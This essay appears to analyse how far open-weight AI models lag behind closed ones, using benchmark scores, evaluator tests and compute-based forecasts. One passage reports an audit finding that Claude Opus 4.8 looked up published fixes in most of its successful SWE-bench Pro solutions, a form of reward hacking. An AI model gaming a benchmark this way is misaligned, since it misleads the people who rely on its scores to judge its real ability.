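The frontier advanced by about one ECI point a month between August 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, if the later model's score were inflated by two points more than the earlier model's, its lag would appear about two months shorter than it really was.

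Inflation of two ECI points is plausible. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 0.89 in log-odds on the altered coding tasks. If one benchmark in ten were inflated by that much, and all ten had a slope of 1 and equal weight, the model's ECI would be about two points too high.

The effect on an individual model's lag depends on which closed models have scores near its own. Taking one point off Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 leaves its look-back lag at 5.0 months, because Gemini 3 Pro is still the first closed model to score at least as high. Taking two points off puts K2.6 below GPT-5, so the lag rises to 8.4 months.

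The same inflation shortens the measured lag by less when the frontier moves faster. Mantell and Stewart give the best models an ECI of 169 in October 2026, about ten points above the best in April. If the scale stayed the same over that period, the frontier gained at least 1.6 points a month, and two points of inflation would shorten the measured lag by little more than a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That suggests an even faster pace, although Epoch changed the index's method that month.

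Inflated scores also affect compute ratios. At nine ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, a two-point difference corresponds to about 1.7 times the compute. If Qwen2-72B's score were two points too high, correcting it would lower the model's compute ratio to GPT-4 from 7.0 to about 4.2.

### Lags on public and private benchmarks

If contamination shortens lags, they should be longer on benchmarks that developers can't see. The 17-benchmark analysis, published in 2026, used about 110 cases in which an open-weight model crossed a score threshold after a closed one. It estimates the recent lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

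Nine of the benchmarks are public, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU, GSM8K, Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The eight private ones are two levels of FrontierMath, two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles, METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, SimpleBench (everyday reasoning), WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems), and a test of understanding long stories.

Few benchmarks have scores for every important model, so the analysts had to decide which crossings to trust. They rejected a crossing if a major untested model would probably have reached the threshold first and changed the lag significantly. If the same two models set the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, they counted it only once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgments and wrote down its reasons. The analysts overruled some of these judgments, always to accept a crossing that Opus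 had rejected.

An AI model's judgments are not necessarily worse than a person's, and others can check them against the published reasons. But the judgments affect the result, and the analysis doesn't report how much the lags would change under a stricter or looser rule.

Several biases could make the lag on private benchmarks look too long. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Some of these companies run the models with small errors, which lowers the models' scores. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and closed developers may have seen ARC questions when testers ran the benchmark on their models. Both would help closed models cross thresholds earlier. Testing more closed models than open-weight ones also lengthens the measured lag, though this affects public benchmarks too.

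On the public benchmarks GSM8K and MMLU, most scores come from the models' developers, who chose their own test conditions. Only three of the nine public benchmarks have scores from a single independent tester that ran every model the same way.

The analysts suspect, though they call this speculation, that the lag is even longer in real work than on private benchmarks. Closed developers have more business customers and get more feedback from them. Also, any developer that trains on tasks with checkable answers is preparing for benchmarks in general, including private ones.

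### Tests by outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can avoid some of these problems by testing open-weight and closed models themselves. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released on June 16, 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

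CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, after checking that it could reproduce two of the developer's reported scores. Poor hosting is therefore unlikely to explain the six months. The table gives CAISI's percentage scores for GLM-5.2 and two closed models newer than GPT-5.2.

| Subject | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS AIME 2025 (public) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 97.1 |
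| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 (public) | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 (public) | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond (public) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 |
| Science | FrontierScience (public) | 74.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 87.1 |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 |

The mathematics benchmarks are saturated, so they can't distinguish the three models. Test conditions also matter, because scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, which is more than the gap between any two of the models.

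The widest gaps are on PortBench, a benchmark CAISI wrote and keeps private, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind Anthropic. But on a private software benchmark, CAISI found it significantly less capable than Claude Opus 4.6, which was released more than four months before GLM-5.2.

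In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks and the upper end from longer exercises, which AISI considers weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it didn't tune its tests to get the best out of them.

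In October, Epoch AI used a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity benchmarks to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in that field. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored about as high as closed models had six to seven months earlier. It scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

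Epoch AI also tested models on furniture assembly, a subject that developers have had little reason to train for. Models answer questions about 60 photos from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models were about seven months behind. With so few photos, a score near 80% has a standard error of about five points, assuming one question per photo. The best score rose by about that much in an average month, so chance could easily shift the estimated lag by a month or more.

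| Evaluator and subject | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6.2 |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0 |
| AISI, long cyber exercises | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |
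| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, furniture | best open-weight model | best earlier closed model | about 7 |

Each comparison should use scores from a single evaluator. A reader of the 17-benchmark analysis pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six points below the official ones. Comparing CAISI's score for an open-weight model with an official score for a closed one would make the lag look longer than it is.

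### Contamination or a different mix of skills

The lag is about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, but contamination may not account for all of the difference. The private benchmarks tend to test unfamiliar puzzles, very hard mathematics and long tasks, while many of the public ones test knowledge and school or competition mathematics. Open-weight models could be further behind on the private benchmarks even without contamination. Several of the public benchmarks are also close to saturated, which shortens the lags measured on them.

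CAISI's two software benchmarks come closer to holding the skill constant, but the result depends on which closed model is compared with GLM-5.2. In log-odds, GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by 0.33 on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 1.60 on the private PortBench, while Claude Opus 4.8 leads by about 0.8 on both. The GPT-5.5 comparison alone would be strong evidence that GLM-5.2's public score is inflated, but the Opus comparison suggests that GPT-5.5 may instead be unusually good at PortBench's kind of task.

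Opus 4.8's public score may also be inflated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. But Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, audited Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had looked up the published fix in 63% of them. If closed models gain more from such shortcuts than open-weight models do, the measured lag is too long.

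The cyber results show no sign of a difference between public and in-house tests. CAISI used public benchmarks and AISI used its own tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6. If contamination alone made lags four months longer on tests developers haven't seen, AISI should have found a lag of about eight months on its short tasks instead of four.

So contamination and training to the test probably explain some of the difference between public and private benchmarks, and the mix of skills explains some of it too. Current data don't show how much each contributes. Finding out would require writing new versions of several benchmarks, matching the originals' difficulty as carefully as GSM1k did, and testing the leading closed models and the open-weight models that matched them. Until then, the lag of about 6 to 7 months on most of the evaluators' broader or less familiar tests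 is a better guide than the 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks. For unfamiliar reasoning problems, 8 to 10 months may be more accurate.

### Checking a claimed match

A reader who sees a claim that a new model has matched an older frontier model can test it in several ways:

- Compare the benchmark's publication date with both models' release dates. The claim is weakest if the benchmark appeared after the frontier model but before the later model, because only the later one could have trained on it.
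- Find out who ran the tests. The same evaluator should have run both models under the same conditions, and should have checked its copy of an open-weight model by reproducing a score that the developer reported.
- Look for a newer or private benchmark of the same skill. If the later model matches on the old benchmark but is far behind on the new one, repeat the comparison with a second frontier model before blaming contamination. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a related check, which compares benchmarks to detect scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release.
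- If there is an altered version of the benchmark, compare how much both models drop. With scores near 70%, the difference between the two drops has a standard error of up to about ten points on 89 tasks and three points on 1,000, so small sets reveal only very large effects.
- Read some of the model's answers. A model that states a rule the task never gave, or writes out the next test question, has probably seen the test.
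- Recalculate the lag with two ECI points taken off the later model's score, and again with each benchmark left out in turn. If the lag changes by several months, report it as a range.

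## Projecting a measured lag forward

Open-weight models have been about six months behind the best closed models. Projecting that they will match today's best closed model in six months is sound only if conditions stay the same. The follower's compute has to remain the same fraction of the leader's, the compute needed for a given capability level has to keep falling at the same rate, and the frontier has to keep moving at a steady pace. Each side also has to hold models back before release for as long as it does now.

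### A follower whose compute keeps growing

Suppose the leader trains a model today with *K* FLOP, and its training compute grows by a factor of *F* each year. A follower has the same methods but always trains with *R* times less compute than the leader is using at that moment. After *t* years, the follower has *KF*<sup>*t*</sup>/*R* FLOP to train with. Matching today's model then takes only *K*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *g* is the yearly fall in required compute. The follower catches up when the two amounts are equal, so

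lag = log *R* / log(*F* × *g*)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts *F* at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Recent spending is consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A dollar also buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so compute is growing roughly 6-fold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI.

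The table gives the lag behind the leader's present model in months, for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Yearly growth of the follower's compute | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 12 | 10 |
| 2.5× | 13.7 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 4.5× | 10.6 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 5× | 10.2 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

At *g* = 3, a follower with a fixed compute budget takes 25 months, far longer than any recent measurement of the open-weight lag. If its compute grows with the leader's, it takes about ten months, which removes much of the apparent conflict between a tenfold compute gap and a lag of four to eight months.

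The fixed-budget follower also falls further behind over time. For the model that the leader will train *s* years from now, its lag is

lag = (log *R* + *s* log *F*) / log *g*

With *F* = 5 and *g* = 10, that is 12 months for today's model and 20 months for next year's. A university group with a flat budget or a company that can no longer raise money is in this position.

*R* is the ratio of the two developers' training compute at the same time. It differs from the compute ratio of a matched pair because the follower's budget grows while it is catching up. With *R* = 10, *F* = 5 and *g* = 10, the follower's budget has grown 2.6-fold by the time it matches the leader's model, so the matching model uses 3.9 times less compute than the original. Using a matched pair's ratio as *R* would make the predicted lag too short.

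The assumption of equal methods is doubtful. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its training compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Differences of that size could cancel a tenfold disadvantage in compute or make it much worse, although the largest differences are among small models.

### When the leader's growth changes

If compute growth slows for everyone, the lag gets longer, and there are reasons to expect a slowdown. Developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4× a year, and Epoch AI expects this to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies have also been buying compute faster than the world's supply grows, and Epoch AI notes that this can't continue once they hold a large share of it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year.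 If training compute grew at that rate, with *g* = 10, the lag in the table would rise from 7.1 months to 8.6.

The follower would be no further behind in capability, because it would still have a tenth of the leader's compute. Both would be improving more slowly. When reasoning models arrived, progress instead sped up. The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A constant gap of 8 points equals a lag of 16 months at the slower rate and 7 months at the faster one. A forecast should therefore project the gap in points as well as in months, because the lag in months can shrink even if followers are not catching up in capability.

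### The forecast for December 3, 2026

Jamie Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) projected, about six months ahead, that the lag would end around December 3, 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, calculated look-back lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that they had been shrinking since about summer 2024. A straight line fitted to those lags reached zero around the December date.

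Dborin put little weight on the line and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from the same company. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately.

By Raschka's measurement, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on December 3. The flat average of five months was therefore too high by about two months, and the falling line was too low by three. Raschka's measurement uses the Progress Index, but the falling line also failed on the Intelligence Index, which it was made for. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index.

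The formula suggests why a line like this shouldn't reach zero. With *F* = 5 and *g* = 10, a ten-month lag corresponds to a 26-fold compute gap and a three-month lag to a 2.7-fold gap. A lag of zero requires the follower to have as much compute as the leader, or to make up the whole difference with better methods. The earlier decline gave no reason to expect either. Starting the line near a peak in the lag also made the decline look steeper.

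Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides the figures for another such forecast. Using METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, it finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with open-weight models 4.4 months behind. That lag is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling. If both rates continued, open-weight models would gain 0.075 doublings a month on closed ones and catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla doesn't make this prediction, and there is little reason to believe it without evidence that open-weight developers are closing the compute gap.

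### Two forecasts of required compute

Scher attached a dated forecast to the estimate of 20× a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The forecast's reference point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Intelligence Index in September 2025. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who disputed Scher's analysis, responded with a forecast for the same target.

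| Forecaster | Least compute to score 65 by September 29, 2026 | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

Shah assumed that the index would behave predictably over the year, but Artificial Analysis rebuilt it in January 2026. VentureBeat reported that the new version dropped three standard benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. The top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, dropped one and changed the weights. On August 6, less than two months before the deadline, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on the index with a score of 63. Taken literally, the target was now higher than the top model's score, although a DeepSeek model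 had passed it a year earlier on an earlier version of the index.

The forecasts therefore need a different scale, such as the ECI or Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model an ECI of 144. On either scale, someone could list the models that had reached DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level by the deadline and look for the one trained with the least compute. Compute estimates for small models from 2026 would be hard to find.

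One candidate is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. In August, Willison reported that it scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it is very likely above the required level. If it used all 27 billion parameters for each token and trained on 18 trillion tokens, as Qwen2.5 did, its training took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above both intervals. It would have matched Scher's central forecast if it had trained on just 1.2 trillion tokens.

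A sparser model could do much better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 2025, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If a successor trained with the same compute reached the target in time, the result would be inside both forecasters' intervals, even though the implied fall in compute would be only about 5× a year, well below either central estimate.

The forecasts remain unsettled, and even a perfect index probably couldn't show which forecaster was closer. The two central forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, but a compute estimate that Epoch labels "Confident" can be wrong by a factor of 3. Forecasters could improve the comparison by naming the index version, keeping a copy of the tests, and stating in advance whose compute estimates count.

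### Why the lag might shrink

A better method doesn't reduce the follower's disadvantage in compute if both sides adopt it. Anson Ho applies this reasoning in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 Epoch AI essay on whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by being more efficient.

Such developers could try to invent better methods faster. Scarce compute gives them a reason to look for methods that use less of it, and DeepSeek has found several. But testing a new method takes compute too, and the leaders can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. Most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute.

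Copying a capability is easier than developing it first. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team needed only seven months to build a similar system. The team's system used about half the training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Researchers who change employers also take knowledge with them, but they move both to and from the leading developers, and the leaders can read what open-weight developers publish. A follower that learned every secret on release day would still need perhaps three months for a new training run.

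Ho considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how followers keep up, since it helps them more than the leaders. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score fell severalfold on GPQA Diamond and far more on a mathematics benchmark. The benefit depends on the student's size. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1% and its 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.8%. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

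If distillation reduced the effective gap *R* from 10 to 3, the formula would give 4.9 months at *g* = 3, close to Epoch's measured lags. This adjustment makes sense only with a rate such as 3×, which comes from pretraining data. Rates of 10× or 16× already include the benefit of distillation, so reducing *R* would count it twice.

Another reason, the policy researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East, is that much of the improvement now comes after a model's first release, through further training or more computation per question. People can do this work on an open-weight model without repeating its pretraining.

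### Why the lag might grow

The leaders are building data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, though smuggled or rented chips could help the followers. The leaders can also use more copies of their best models to speed up their research.

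Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, had expected these advantages to show up already. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, he calls it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead since the second half of 2025.

The surprise is smaller if the lag grows only logarithmically with the compute gap. With *F* = 5 and *g* = 10, doubling *R* adds about two months to the lag. If the leaders' compute grew 5× a year and the followers' 4×, *R* would take three years to double. The extra two months would be hard to see, because the choice of scale alone can change a lag by more than that. Ho suspects that the capability gap has stayed about the same because the overall compute gap has, which is also consistent with the formula.

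Lambert still expects American closed developers to draw clearly ahead. One reason is that the companies behind tools such as Claude Code and Codex may be able to train directly on private feedback from people who use them for real work. Open-weight developers see much less of how people use their models, because other companies often run those models. Lambert also expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money, possibly from late 2026, and expects the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. That prediction can't be judged until well into 2027.

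Lambert and Ho disagree about how much distillation matters. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues that it matters less now that models learn more from their own attempts at tasks, and the mid-2026 bets include the claim that restrictions on distillation wouldn't decide the balance. Ho agrees that followers need their own reinforcement learning but gives distillation more weight. A period when followers couldn't distill from the strongest models would test this, because the lag should grow noticeably if Ho is right.

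Restricted release could create such a period. If a leader offers its best model only to selected customers, it keeps competitors from training on the model's outputs, which should lengthen the true lag. It also keeps the model off public leaderboards, which shortens the measured lag. These effects could offset each other in the measured lag for months, concealing both.

In February, Lambert expected the lag to stay at six to nine months. The six to seven months that Barry found for cybersecurity in October fits that forecast, but the 93 days on the Progress Index in December is shorter. The open-weight lag also depends on companies' decisions about what to release. If Moonshot or Z.ai stopped publishing the weights of its best models, the lag could jump even if those models were no further behind the frontier.

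### What a sudden jump does to the average

The formula assumes smooth progress, but the frontier often moves in jumps. Suppose closed models gain one point a month and open-weight models follow five months behind. A closed developer then releases a model that is six points better than the last one, after which both sides gain one point a month. The gap in points rises immediately from 5 to 11. The look-back lag stays at five months for another five months, because open-weight models are still passing levels from before the jump. It then climbs to eleven months as they pass the levels that the new model reached all at once. Averaging the lags measured just after the jump would therefore give a forecast of five months for a model that takes eleven to match.

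Such a forecast can go out of date quickly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR employee says that their software engineering predictions for the year, published on January 14, already seemed much too conservative a month later.

The jump that spring was partly hidden from public measurements. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before the release of Claude Fable 5. A lag measured from Fable 5's release in June leaves out those 114 days. Amazon's Ergo was released 175 days after Fable 5, but about 290 days after the assumed end of Mythos's training.

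A jump doesn't always lengthen the lag. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leader finds a new approach and pulls ahead, and the others then work out how the leader did it. If the approach is easy to copy, followers can make nearly the same jump soon after, as DeepSeek did with reasoning in January 2025. Tunguz sees a similar cycle in users' ratings, and Mozilla writes that the gap "resets every release cycle."

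Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on September 1. By early December the gap was 11 to 12 points. Some of that increase may come from the index itself, which by then had moved to version 5.0.1 and used a different set of tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI had also released stronger models in the meantime, and such releases widen the gap until a stronger open-weight model comes out.

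A forecast of the next lag should therefore reflect the spread of past lags as well as their average. At release, Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 71, 130, 95 and 64 days behind on Raschka's measure, an average of 90 days. If the lag of the next leading open-weight model comes from the same bell-shaped distribution, its 90% range is about 12 to 168 days. This range is based on only four releases, and a jump larger than any since 2024 could put the next lag outside it.
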